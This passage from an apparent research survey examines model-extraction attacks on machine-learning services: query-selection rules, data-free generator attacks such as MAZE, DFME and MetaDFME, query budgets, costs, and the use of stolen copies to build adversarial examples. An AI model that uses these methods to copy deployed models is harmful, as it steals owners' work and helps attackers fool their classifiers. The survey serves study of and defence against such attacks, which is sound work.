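Chandrasekaran and colleagues moved that search onto the attacker's own computer. Their attack generates a batch of random inputs, scores them with the current substitute, and queries only the one whose score is closest to zero. It then retrains the substitute and repeats the process. In effect, the attacker invents a pool and uses uncertainty sampling on it.

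| Data set | Earlier attack: queries | Accuracy | New attack: queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

On Adult, a set of census records, the new attack makes fewer errors than the earlier one and uses 48 queries instead of 10,901. On the other three data sets it uses between a fifth and an eleventh of the queries but makes 3.5 to 5 times as many errors. The last few percentage points of accuracy usually take the most queries, so the new attack may use fewer partly because it stops earlier. A fair comparison would need the number of queries at which the earlier attack first reached 94.5% accuracy on Mushroom, but the table gives only its final result.

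The two decision-tree attacks use different information from the service. Tramèr and colleagues' path-finding attack needs the service to identify the leaf that each input reaches and to accept inputs with missing features. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' attack uses only labels. For each random input, it compares the best current tree with the best alternative that would give this input a different label. If both fit the earlier answers about equally well, it queries the input. If the alternative fits much worse, it usually skips the input, and it compensates by giving extra weight to the answers it does request.

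| Data set | Path-finding: queries | Labels only: queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 18,323 | 244,188 | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| Steak | 5,205 | 1,334 | 52.1% | 73.1% |
| Iris | 246 | 361 | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| GSS happiness | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.0% | 79.3% |

Hiding the leaf identifiers makes the attack take about 13 times as many queries on the two data sets with the largest query counts. At Amazon's price for other models, the cost of the attack on Adult would rise from $1.83 to $24.42, which is still unlikely to deter an attacker.

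Steak, a survey about how people like their steak cooked, is only an apparent exception. The attack with less information needed only a quarter as many queries there, but it produced a poor copy. The copy is right on 73.1% of test inputs and the target on only 52.1%, so the two must disagree on at least 21% of inputs. Similar accuracies, as on Adult, don't guarantee agreement either, because the copy and the target could be wrong about different people.

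Both attacks in each of these comparisons invent their inputs. The experiments show that the rule for choosing invented queries matters a great deal, but they don't measure how well the same attacker could have done with a pool of real census records. The evidence on that question still comes from the theory of halfspaces.

### A close copy that fails on real inputs

The halfspace attacks aim for a small geometric error because doing so requires no knowledge of D. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a geometric error of 0.0001 means the copy is wrong on about one input in 31,000. The copy may be wrong much more often on real inputs.

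Suppose a lender's first feature is +1 for applicants who own a home and −1 for those who don't, and the second is income. The target model uses only the first, so its weights are w = (1, 0). A copy with w = (1, 0.0001) has a geometric error of 0.0001. But for an applicant who earns 30,000, income adds 3 to the copy's score, which outweighs the ±1 from home ownership. The copy approves everyone at that income, so if half of them don't own a home, it is wrong half the time.

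If the geometric error is ε, the target's and the copy's scores for an input x differ by at most ε times the length of x. The copy can be wrong only where the target's score is smaller in magnitude than that, so it is most at risk of error on large inputs close to the boundary. A copy with a large geometric error can still match the target on every real input if those inputs stay well away from the boundary. An attacker who knows roughly how large incomes are can avoid the lender's problem by dividing them by 100,000 before starting.

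Even a few real inputs can help in this way, and some methods use them more directly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe one that invents an input near the boundary and then queries the real input closest to it. Another queries real inputs after making only small changes to them. Both methods keep the queries in the region where the copy has to be right, but they don't use the distant inputs that made the circle so easy.

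## Where do queries come from when the target is a neural network?

Distant queries helped with the circle because a straight line continues unchanged even a million radii away. But a neural network's answers to inputs unlike its training data reveal little about its answers to ordinary inputs, so an attacker who queries it with random noise mostly learns how it responds to noise.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, queried a classifier of handwritten digits with noise, and their substitute models failed to learn. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, report that noise queries gave a copy with about a tenth of the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, which is about as good as guessing. Tramèr and colleagues' equation-solving attack needed few queries to copy logistic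 regression. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, tried it on large image classifiers and got copies no better than chance.

An attacker can't query every possible input. For example, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades. The attacker therefore needs inputs that resemble the ones the target was built for, and can get them by altering a few real images, using a large public collection, or training a second network to generate them.

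### Shifting a few real images

Papernot and colleagues start with a handful of real images and make new ones from them. The attacker queries the images it has, trains a substitute on the answers, and uses the substitute to decide how to change each image. If y is the label that the target gave to image x, and F_y(x) is the substitute's score for that label, the new image is

x′ = x + λ · sign(∇F_y(x)).

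The gradient ∇F_y(x) lists how much the substitute's score for label y rises or falls when each pixel gets slightly brighter. The formula keeps only the signs, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount, λ. Suppose an image has two pixels, 0.5 and 0.2, and the substitute's score for "7" rises with the first and falls with the second. With λ = 0.1, the new image is (0.6, 0.1). The attacker owns the substitute, so they can compute this image without querying the target and need a query only to label it.

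Each round adds one shifted version of every image in the set, so the set doubles. After six rounds, 100 images become 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400.

Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that they had trained through MetaMind, an online service that returned only labels. The classifier was 94.97% accurate. With 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad, the substitute's accuracy rose from 18.7% to 67.0% after six rounds. With 150 images from the MNIST test set, it reached 81.2%, though by the same doubling rule that run took 9,600 queries.

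Those figures are accuracies, but Papernot and colleagues measured agreement in a separate experiment on a digit-recognition network in their own laboratory. They started from 100 test images. After nine rounds, or 51,200 queries by the formula, the substitute gave the same label as the target on 78.0% of test images. Reversing the sign of λ every few rounds raised this to 89.3%.

They suggest that reversal helps because repeated shifts in one direction push pixels past black or white, where the program has to cut them off. Another possible reason follows from the formula. A positive λ raises the substitute's score for the label that the target has just given, which moves the image further from the substitute's boundary, the opposite of what uncertainty sampling does. A negative λ moves the image towards the boundary, where the attacker has more to learn.

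Much of the doubling is unnecessary. In another variant, the attacker doubles the set for three rounds and then shifts only 400 randomly chosen images per round. Nine rounds then take 3,200 queries instead of 51,200. Combined with the reversals, this variant reached 82.9% agreement, which is higher than plain doubling reached with sixteen times as many queries.

Papernot and colleagues used their copy to construct adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer, and then tried these on the target. An agreement of 80% or 90% on handwritten digits is poor for anyone who wants to avoid paying for the service, but it was enough for this purpose. Examples made with the 81% accurate substitute fooled MetaMind's model 84.2% of the time, and the 67% accurate one was nearly as useful, at 78.7%. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, likewise separates attacks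 of this kind from attempts to copy a model's function.

Shifting also does badly on harder images. When Kariyappa and colleagues used it to copy models, the substitutes had 13% of the target's accuracy on traffic signs and 18% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. One likely reason is that every query is an altered version of a starting image. With λ = 0.1, six rounds can change a pixel by at most 0.6, and they can't turn a photograph of one street sign into a photograph of another taken in the rain.

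### Borrowing other people's photographs

An attacker with no images from the target's own field can download millions of other images to use as queries. In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) sent 3,420,662 photographs from two public collections, ImageNet and Microsoft COCO, to image classifiers and trained copies using only the single label returned for each photograph. A facial-expression classifier has to assign an expression, such as happy or sad, even to a photograph of a bus, but its choice still depends on the features it uses for faces.

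They attacked three classifiers of their own: one for seven facial expressions, one for nine kinds of object, and one for pedestrian crossings in satellite images.

| Task | Target's accuracy | Copy from public photographs | Copy from images of the task | Same images with their true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 88.7% | 83.0% | 83.4% | 82.5% |
| Objects | 95.3% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 82.1% |
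| Crossings | 95.8% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.8% |

The last two columns use the same small sets of relevant images. Networks trained on the target's labels, including its mistakes, did better on all three tasks than networks trained on the correct labels, most clearly on objects. The target's labels therefore do more for an attacker than save the cost of hiring people to label images.

The results for public photographs depend heavily on the set-up. Target and copy had the same architecture, and both started from a pretrained network, trained on faces for the first task and on ImageNet for the other two. The copy had therefore learned a lot about images before the first query. ImageNet also contains many pictures of dogs, ships and lorries, so it is not entirely "unrelated" to the object task.

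Correia-Silva and colleagues then attacked a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure Emotion API. Labelling all 3.4 million photographs took four days and cost $342.07. The service classified 35.1% of the test images correctly and the copy 34.1%, which is 97.3% of the service's accuracy. With accuracy this low, the two could still disagree about most faces. A second copy scored 35.4% after training on 65,660 pictures of faces, which the service labelled for $6.57.

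Sending every photograph wastes queries if most of them reveal little about the target. Orekondy and colleagues describe their attack as a special case of pool-based active learning in which the attacker assembles the pool of photographs without knowing what data the target learned from. The attacker receives a probability for every class and tries to get the best copy from a fixed number of queries. The simple version, which they call Knockoff Nets, picks photographs at random.

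The other version learns which photographs to pick. It sorts the pool into groups, for example by the categories the collection's owners have already assigned, and gives each group a probability. It draws a group, queries the target with photographs from it, and computes a reward from the answers. The reward can come from a confident answer, answers that spread over many of the target's classes, or a large difference between the target's answer and the copy's prediction. If the reward is higher than usual, the group becomes more likely to be drawn again. When the target classifies birds, the method should soon send mostly photographs of birds. This is called a bandit method, after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine, because a gambler faced with several machines can only find out which one pays best by playing them.

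The reward for large differences resembles the active-learning rules described earlier, since it steers the attacker towards inputs where the copy is wrong. The reward for confidence steers the attacker towards the kind of images the target was trained on, since high confidence on an image probably means that the training data included similar ones. A learner with a proper sample from D would not need to search for such images.

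Orekondy and colleagues report that querying with random photographs already produces a copy that performs well, and that learned selection saves queries "in certain settings". They also report copying an image-analysis service reasonably well for as little as $30. Learned selection is harder to check than random selection because, as *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) notes, it has no official code. That paper had to reimplement it from the description. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses it, with the reward for large differences.

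This attacker has more to work with than the description "black-box" suggests. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), a study of the same attack, points out that it assumes the attacker gets a full set of probabilities for every query and can start the copy from a public pretrained network. The copy's accuracy also depends on the pool of images. In Kariyappa and colleagues' tests, Knockoff Nets produced copies with up to 97% of the target's accuracy when the borrowed images were similar to the target's, but only 41% when the attacker queried a clothing classifier with handwritten digits.

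### Inventing images that expose disagreement

Kariyappa and colleagues assume that the attacker has no images. Their attack, MAZE, uses a generator, a network that turns random numbers into an image. The attacker sends the image to the target and compares the target's probabilities with the copy's, then trains the copy to make the difference smaller and the generator to make it larger. As the copy improves, the generator has to find new images on which the copy still differs from the target, and these become the next queries.

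Training the copy is straightforward because the attacker can look inside it. Training the generator is harder. To increase the disagreement between the copy and the target, the attacker must know how that disagreement would change if each pixel changed slightly. This depends partly on the target, which the attacker can't look inside, so it has to find out by querying the target.

Let L(x) be the disagreement on image x. The attacker picks a direction u, a list of small changes to all the pixels, moves the image a tiny distance ε that way, and queries the target again. The slope in that direction is about

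(L(x + εu) − L(x)) / ε.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Measuring the slope for each number separately takes 3,072 queries, plus one for the original image. One adjustment of the generator using a batch of 256 images would then take 786,688 queries, so a budget of 20 million queries would allow 25 adjustments.

Attackers therefore measure the slope in only one or a few random directions and use the result as a rough estimate of the full gradient. With one direction per image, an adjustment takes 512 queries instead of 786,688. The estimate is right on average, but a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is typically about 89 degrees from the one the attacker wants, so each adjustment helps only a little and the generator needs a great many of them. MAZE would need far more queries if it estimated slopes for the generator's millions of parameters.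 It estimates them only for the pixels, because the attacker can calculate how the pixels depend on the generator without querying the target.

The resulting copies had between 91% and 99% of the target's accuracy on four image data sets. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) introduced a similar attack, usually called DFME, which measures one random direction per estimate. Its standard budget is 2 million queries for SVHN, where the copy reached 95.2% accuracy, and 20 million for CIFAR-10, or 400 times the number of images in CIFAR-10's training set. At the $0.0001 per query that Correia-Silva and colleagues paid, 20 million queries would cost $2,000. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) says that MAZE and DFME use millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets uses thousands.

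Estimating slopes also requires probabilities. If the service returns only labels, a tiny change to an image almost never changes the answer, so the attacker sees a slope of zero nearly everywhere. *CaBaGe* (2024) lists both the high number of queries and the poor results with labels alone as weaknesses of DFME.

### Replacing the target with a second copy

Later attacks avoid estimating slopes through the target. DisGUIDE, by Rosenthal and colleagues, trains two copies at once and trains the generator to produce images on which they disagree. The attacker can calculate exactly how to increase that disagreement because it owns both copies. It queries the target only to label the finished images, so the attack works even if the target returns nothing but a label.

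The idea is close to CAL, except that it uses two networks in place of the whole version space. If they give an image different labels, at least one of them must differ from the target, so the target's label will reveal an error. The generator isn't trained to find images that both networks mislabel in the same way.

In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) found that the accuracy of DisGUIDE's copies swings widely during an attack. In one run on CIFAR-10, the copy was 51.4% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. An attacker without real images can't test the copy, so can't tell when to stop. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the swings to the generator, which changes its style of image every time the copies change, so the copies learn from a different distribution in each round.

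The MetaDFME attack keeps a base generator that changes slowly. In each round, the attacker duplicates it, adapts the duplicate to the current pair of copies in two training steps, and uses the duplicate to make that round's queries. The attacker then moves the base generator part of the way towards the duplicate, so the base generator tends to keep only what is useful in every round. The attacker also retrains the copies on old queries from memory, which requires no new queries.

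With labels alone, MetaDFME's copy reached about 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after roughly 2 million queries, a tenth of DFME's standard budget. After 10 million queries, it reached 85.2%, compared with 81.8% for DisGUIDE's copy. The target was 95.6% accurate, so even the better copy made more than three times as many errors. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, MetaDFME's copy reached 56.4% after 10 million queries, compared with 77.3% for the target.

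Attacks that estimate slopes, such as MAZE and DFME, also spend many of their queries on training the generator. Nguyen and colleagues mention attacks that do some of this training beforehand on public images, without querying the target. A ready-made image generator should offer the same advantage. An extended version of MAZE that starts with only 100 of the target's training images reduces the number of queries by a factor of 2 to 24.

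### Comparing the budgets

| Source of queries | Attacker starts with | Answers used | Queries | Target | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted images (Papernot and colleagues) | 100 hand-drawn digits | Labels | 6,400 | Digits, 95.0% accurate | 67.0% accurate |
| Shifted images, reversals and 400 per round (Papernot and colleagues) | 100 MNIST digits | Labels | 3,200 | Digits | 82.9% agreement |
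| Public photographs (Correia-Silva and colleagues) | Public collections, pretrained network | Labels | 3.4 million | Nine kinds of object, 95.3% | 94.0% |
| Public photographs (Correia-Silva and colleagues) | Public collections, pretrained network | Labels | 3.4 million | Azure emotions, 35.1% | 34.1% |
| Public photographs, random or selected (Orekondy and colleagues) | Public collection, pretrained network | Probabilities | Thousands | Image-analysis service | "Reasonable", for $30 |
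| Generator, MAZE (Kariyappa and colleagues) | No images | Probabilities | Millions | Four image data sets | 91–99% of target's accuracy |
| Generator, DFME (*Data-Free Model Extraction*) | No images | Probabilities | 2 million | SVHN | 95.2% |
| Generator, DFME, re-run (Nguyen and colleagues) | No images | Probabilities | 4 million | SVHN, 96.5% | 86.3% |
| Generator, DFME, re-run (Nguyen and colleagues) | No images | Probabilities | 30 million | CIFAR-10, 95.6% | 59.1% |
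| Generator, MetaDFME (Nguyen and colleagues) | No images | Labels | 2 million | SVHN, 96.5% | 95.7% |
| Generator, MetaDFME (Nguyen and colleagues) | No images | Labels | About 2 million | CIFAR-10, 95.6% | About 75% |
| Generator, MetaDFME (Nguyen and colleagues) | No images | Labels | 10 million | CIFAR-10, 95.6% | 85.2% |

Most of these rows can't be ranked against one another. The 82.9% in the second row is agreement rather than accuracy, and Papernot and colleagues weren't trying to maximize either. The gap between the third row's 94.0% and MetaDFME's 75% or 85.2% can't be attributed to the queries alone, even though the third row's object classifier covers nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The third-row copy started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while the attackers with generators had no images.

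Even two results for the same method can be hard to compare. The re-run of DFME on SVHN used twice as many queries as the original and ended nine percentage points lower. Part of the reason may be the scale of the pixel values. The generators in these attacks produce values between −1 and 1, and Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the DisGUIDE experiments had rescaled the target's own data to the same range, although the paper doesn't mention it. A real attacker would rarely know the target's range, so Nguyen and colleagues left the data unscaled in all their experiments, including those with DFME.

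The safest comparison is between MetaDFME and DisGUIDE, which Nguyen and colleagues ran on the same targets with the same budgets, using only the targets' labels. MetaDFME beat DisGUIDE by 3.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on SVHN.

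## Do uncertainty sampling and core-set selection beat random querying?

Orekondy and colleagues got good copies by querying with randomly chosen photographs, a method that needs no computation or earlier answers to select queries. A more complex rule is worth using only if it beats random selection. Active learning offers several rules for choosing queries from a pool, and an attacker can apply them using only the current substitute model, without extra queries.

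### Uncertainty, coverage and distance

For each pool item x, the substitute outputs a probability for every class. Write pⱼ(x) for the probability of class j, p₍₁₎(x) for the largest of these probabilities and p₍₂₎(x) for the second largest. Uncertainty sampling has three common versions:

- Entropy: query the items with the highest H(x) = −Σⱼ pⱼ(x) ln pⱼ(x).
- Least confidence: query the items with the highest 1 − p₍₁₎(x).
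- Margin: query the items with the lowest p₍₁₎(x) − p₍₂₎(x).

With two classes, all three measures rank the items closest to 50–50 first. With more classes, their rankings can differ because margin depends only on the two most probable classes, while entropy depends on all of them.

Core-set selection aims for coverage instead. A core-set is a small subset that can stand in for a whole collection. The usual method is greedy k-center, which queries the pool item that lies farthest from its nearest queried neighbour. If the attacker measures distance between the substitute's probabilities, the next pick is

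x\* = arg max min ‖p(x) − p(c)‖²,

where the maximum is over pool items x, the minimum is over queried items c, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared differences. The attacker then counts x\* as queried and repeats the step until it has enough items for the round.

A third approach queries the items closest to the substitute's decision boundary. No simple formula gives an item's distance from the boundary of a deep network, so DFAL (DeepFool-based active learning) estimates it with DeepFool. This algorithm searches for a small change to an input that makes a network switch labels. If x̂ is the changed version of x, DFAL queries the items with the lowest ‖x − x̂‖². The attacker runs DeepFool on its own substitute and sends only the original items to the target.

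DFAL can pick many similar items near the same part of the decision boundary, while k-center can pick items far from any boundary. *ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) therefore also tests the two in sequence. DFAL first makes a shortlist as long as the whole query budget, and k-center then picks each round's queries from it.

### One round by hand

Suppose a target model sorts photographs into cats, dogs and buses. The attacker has queried two photographs, and the substitute model now assigns them the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.20, 0.60, 0.20). Five photographs remain in the pool.

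| Item | Cat | Dog | Bus | Entropy | Least confidence | Margin | Squared distance to nearest queried item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.09 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.140 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.118 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.815 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.005 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.020 |

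Entropy and least confidence pick A, where the substitute's probabilities are spread almost evenly across the classes. Margin picks B, where cat and dog have nearly equal probabilities. The k-center rule picks C, even though it has the lowest entropy, because it is farthest from its nearest queried photograph. C's squared distance is 1.445 from the first queried photograph and 0.815 from the second, and the rule uses the smaller number. The attacker has not yet queried anything that the substitute classifies as a bus, so C is in the least covered part of the pool.

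If the attacker can send two queries per round, entropy adds B. K-center counts C as queried and then adds A, the farthest remaining item, at a distance of 0.140. The two rules then share one query out of two. If DFAL had shortlisted A, B and E, k-center would have started with A and could not have chosen C.

### Six targets at five budgets

Pal and colleagues tested the rules on six targets they had trained themselves. Three classified images of handwritten digits (MNIST), ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and 43 kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB). The other three classified short film reviews (MR) and long ones (IMDB) as positive or negative, and news articles (AG News) by topic.

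The image pool held 100,000 small ImageNet pictures, with another 20,000 for validation. The text pool held 80,000 samples from WikiText-2, plus 9,000 for validation. The targets returned only labels, and each substitute had the same architecture as its target.

With a budget of 20,000 queries, the attacker spends 4,000 on a validation set and 2,000 on a random seed set. The other 14,000 go out in ten rounds of 1,400, and the attacker retrains the substitute from scratch after each round. The random baseline uses the same total but needs no rounds. At this budget, the copies agreed with their targets on the following percentages of test inputs:

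| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | MR | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.90 | 71.38 | 79.49 | 79.46 | 74.70 | 82.76 |
| Uncertainty (entropy) | 96.77 | 72.99 | 80.07 | 81.24 | 81.78 | 83.47 |
| k-center | 96.47 | 72.97 | 83.59 | 81.96 | 80.24 | 84.21 |
| DFAL | 96.84 | 71.52 | 83.43 | – | – | – |
| DFAL, then k-center | 97.65 | 73.47 | 84.29 | – | – | – |

The text columns have no DFAL results because DeepFool is hard to adapt to text. In their conference slides, Pal and colleagues report that the combined rule improves on random querying by 1.82%, 2.92% and 6.04%. These are relative gains, equal to 1.75, 2.09 and 4.80 percentage points.

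Pal and colleagues repeated the comparison at 10,000, 15,000, 25,000 and 30,000 queries. The average gain over random across all five budgets, in percentage points, comes to:

| Target | Uncertainty | k-center | DFAL | DFAL, then k-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| GTSRB | −0.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| MR | 1.7 | 2.1 | – | – |
| IMDB | 2.5 | 3.3 | – | – |
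| AG News | 1.4 | 1.0 | – | – |

The k-center rule beat random querying in 28 of the 30 combinations of target and budget, and uncertainty sampling beat it in 23. The combined rule had the best result in 8 of the 15 image combinations, but its average gain across those 15 was 1.8 points, the same as for k-center alone, so adding the DeepFool step did not raise the average. Uncertainty sampling gained 0.4 points on images and 1.9 on text.

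The gains show no consistent trend as the query budget grows. Averaged over the six targets, k-center gained 2.6 points at 10,000 queries, 1.4 at 15,000, 2.6 at 20,000, 1.3 at 25,000 and 1.9 at 30,000.

The type of output the service returned affected agreement much more than the selection rule did. With 10,000 queries, getting probabilities instead of labels raised agreement by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on GTSRB. Doubling the number of rounds to 20 added less than one point on any image target.

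Choosing queries carefully also did little to help an attacker make adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, examples made with the copy trained on random queries fooled the target 85.8% of the time, slightly more often than those made with copies trained using k-center, DFAL or the combined rule. MNIST was the only dataset with a large difference, where the success rate was 59.6% for DFAL and 49.8% for random queries.

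### How much is noise

Pal and colleagues give one figure for each selection rule and query budget, without repeated runs or any measure of spread. The figures suggest that runs vary a lot. On IMDB, random querying reached 78.8% agreement with 15,000 queries, 74.7% with 20,000 and 80.7% with 25,000. More queries shouldn't make a copy four points worse, and the test set's sampling error is too small to explain the drop, at about 0.3 points for 25,000 reviews. The dip probably comes from an unlucky choice of queries or an unlucky training run.

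The study's largest gain, 7.1 points for uncertainty sampling, comes from this dip in random querying's score. If random querying had scored the average of its results at the two neighbouring budgets, uncertainty sampling's gain would have been 2.0 points, and k-center's would have been 0.5 instead of 5.5.

The small test set for MR is also a problem. Pal and colleagues list only 1,000 test samples in their supplement, so an agreement near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The 2.5-point gain for k-center at 20,000 queries amounts to 25 reviews.

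A single gain of one or two points therefore means very little. But the average gain for k-center is positive on all six targets, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times if it were no better than random querying. I think the direction of the effect is fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain.

Measuring the size of the gain would take repeated runs. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, reliably detecting a two-point gain takes about 16 runs of each rule. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) calls a single run of the random baseline insufficient for any study of active learning. It cites a survey in which random sampling's reported performance varied by as much as 13% between studies with the same data and settings.

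### When uncertainty does worse than random

The next comparison was unfavorable to uncertainty sampling. *Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports results for four image classifiers, each copied with 30,000 label-only queries from a pool of 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. One was trained on Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object) and another on CUBS-200 (200 species of bird). The table shows agreement in percent.

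| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUBS-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.9 | 42.8 | 61.2 | 36.9 |
| Entropy | 75.3 | 40.8 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| k-center | 75.7 | 42.8 | 61.2 | 37.7 |
| Ensemble of five models | 83.0 | 49.9 | 64.9 | 41.7 |
| Ensemble's ResNet-34 alone, best result | 75.3 | 44.4 | 61.9 | 39.2 |

Entropy sampling did worse than random querying on all four targets, by about two points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and almost five on Caltech-256 and CUBS-200. K-center did about as well as random. Pal and colleagues also report results for 30,000 label-only queries on CIFAR-10, so the two studies can be compared directly there. Random querying reached about 77% in both, but k-center was 1.4 points ahead of it in one and 1.2 points behind in the other. Again, without repeated runs, we can't tell whether that reversal is real.

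Jindal and colleagues propose an ensemble. The attacker trains five different networks on the same answers, averages their probabilities, and queries the items with the highest entropy in the average. In another version, the networks vote, and the attacker queries the items with the most evenly split votes. Three votes for cat and two for dog give an entropy of 0.67, while five votes for cat give zero. This resembles CAL and DisGUIDE.

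The ensemble beat random querying by 4 to 7 points, but that compares five networks with one. Some of the five were also stronger than the baseline's network. EfficientNet alone reached 87.1% agreement on CIFAR-10, more than the whole ensemble. A fair test would train the same five networks on random queries, but the paper doesn't report one.

The table's last row is a fairer test, because this ensemble member has the same architecture as the target. Its best result is 1.6 points below random querying on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 to 2.3 points above it on the other three datasets. So most of the ensemble's gain seems to come from the extra networks, and only a little from better queries.

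*MExMI* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2022) compared selection rules with one another but not with random querying, averaging five trials for each result. On CIFAR-10 with 16,000 queries, k-center reached 86.3% agreement, entropy 84.7% and DFAL 82.9%. On AG News with 30,000 queries, k-center beat entropy by 3.7 points, whereas Pal and colleagues had found entropy 1.1 points ahead at the same budget. The two studies used different models and pools, which apparently reversed the order.

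Xiao and colleagues mainly propose combining selection with membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a particular input was in a model's training data. Their attacker favours pool items that were probably in the target's training data. This raised DFAL's agreement on CIFAR-10 from 82.9% to 94.1%, but a third of the pool was the target's own training images. When the pool contained none of them, the gain fell from 11.1 points to 2.8.

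Even without the filter, including those training images in the pool raised DFAL's agreement by 6.6 points, more than any selection rule gained on CIFAR-10 in Pal and colleagues' experiments. This fits the argument in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that improvements depend mostly on the data an attacker starts with.

Active learning has also had disappointing results outside model extraction. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* describes a 2018 comparison of seven rules for annotating long environmental recordings, in which margin sampling never beat the baseline. According to the paper, selection can match or do worse than random when there are very few labels to start from, when batches are large, or when the pool differs from the data that matter. An attacker who uses a borrowed pool and sends a thousand or more queries per round may face at least the last two conditions.

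### Rules that combine several criteria

Much larger gains appear in Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*. Their attack starts with random queries, then filters the pool three times in each round:

1. Keep the items with the highest entropy.
2. For each of these, calculate how the entropy would change if the input changed slightly. Group the items by the result, with as many groups as there are classes, and keep items near the centres of the groups. This keeps the selection varied.
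3. Find the already queried items on which the copy still differs most from the target, and query the remaining candidates closest to them.

The attacker can't know where the copy is wrong without querying the target model, so the third step assumes that new mistakes lie near old ones.

Karmakar and Basu ran each labels-only attack ten times and compared Marich with k-center, least confidence, margin, entropy and random querying. They report figures only for the best of these five alternatives, so Marich's lead over random querying is at least as large as the one shown here. The figures are for accuracy, not agreement with the target model.

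| Target | Source of queries | Queries | Marich | Best rival | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 74.0% | 52.6% | 21.4 |
| Digits, logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 959 | 81.1% | 77.9% | 3.1 |
| Digits, neural network | Handwritten letters | 6,317 | 86.8% | 82.5% | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | ImageNet | 8,429 | 56.1% | 40.7% | 15.5 |
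| BBC News, BERT | AG News | 1,070 | 87.0% | 76.4% | 10.6 |

The paper's text gives different numbers for some of these attacks. For the second row, it gives accuracies of 86.8% and 79.1%, which would more than double the lead.

Marich's 15.5-point lead on CIFAR-10 may also be partly due to badly trained baselines. The best of the five reached only 41% accuracy with 8,429 ImageNet queries, while Pal and colleagues got 64% agreement with 10,000 random queries. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the measures and networks differ and Karmakar and Basu made the task harder by copying a ResNet with a simpler network. Karmakar and Basu's results are good evidence that Marich beats these particular baselines, but weaker evidence that ordinary entropy or k-center selection beats random querying.

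Other kinds of data call for other criteria. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CEGA*, attack graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as a map of linked medical concepts. A node's label depends partly on its neighbours, so a well-connected node may tell the attacker more than an isolated one. CEGA measures this with PageRank, the score originally used to rank web pages:

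r(v) = (1 − ξ)/N + ξ Σ r(w)/L(w).

The sum covers every node w that links to v. N is the number of nodes, L(w) is the number of links out of w, and ξ is usually 0.85. A node scores highly if other high-scoring nodes link to it and have few links elsewhere.

CEGA also ranks nodes by entropy and by how far they lie from groups that the attacker has already queried heavily. It then queries the nodes with the best combined rank, a few at a time. For attackers with more computing time, Wang and colleagues suggest replacing entropy with a test that makes small random changes to a node's features and counts how often the predicted label stays the same. Like DFAL, this test favors inputs close to the decision boundary. They report that CEGA beats comparable methods on accuracy and agreement with the target model under tight query limits.

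### A target the copy can match exactly

Selecting queries worked far better on a simpler target. In *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, Gaikwad (2026) copied a logistic regression that predicts income from 68 features. The substitute was also a logistic regression, so it could in principle match the target exactly. Gaikwad compared random querying with a version of ActiveThief that queries where the substitute is least certain. Each result is an average of 20 runs.

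| Queries | Disagreement, random | Disagreement, uncertainty | Random queries needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.2% | 36.9% | Fewer than 5 |
| 50 | 19.2% | 18.5% | About 54 |
| 200 | 9.5% | 5.3% | About 400 |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.6% | About 4,100 |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.02% | More than 5,000 |

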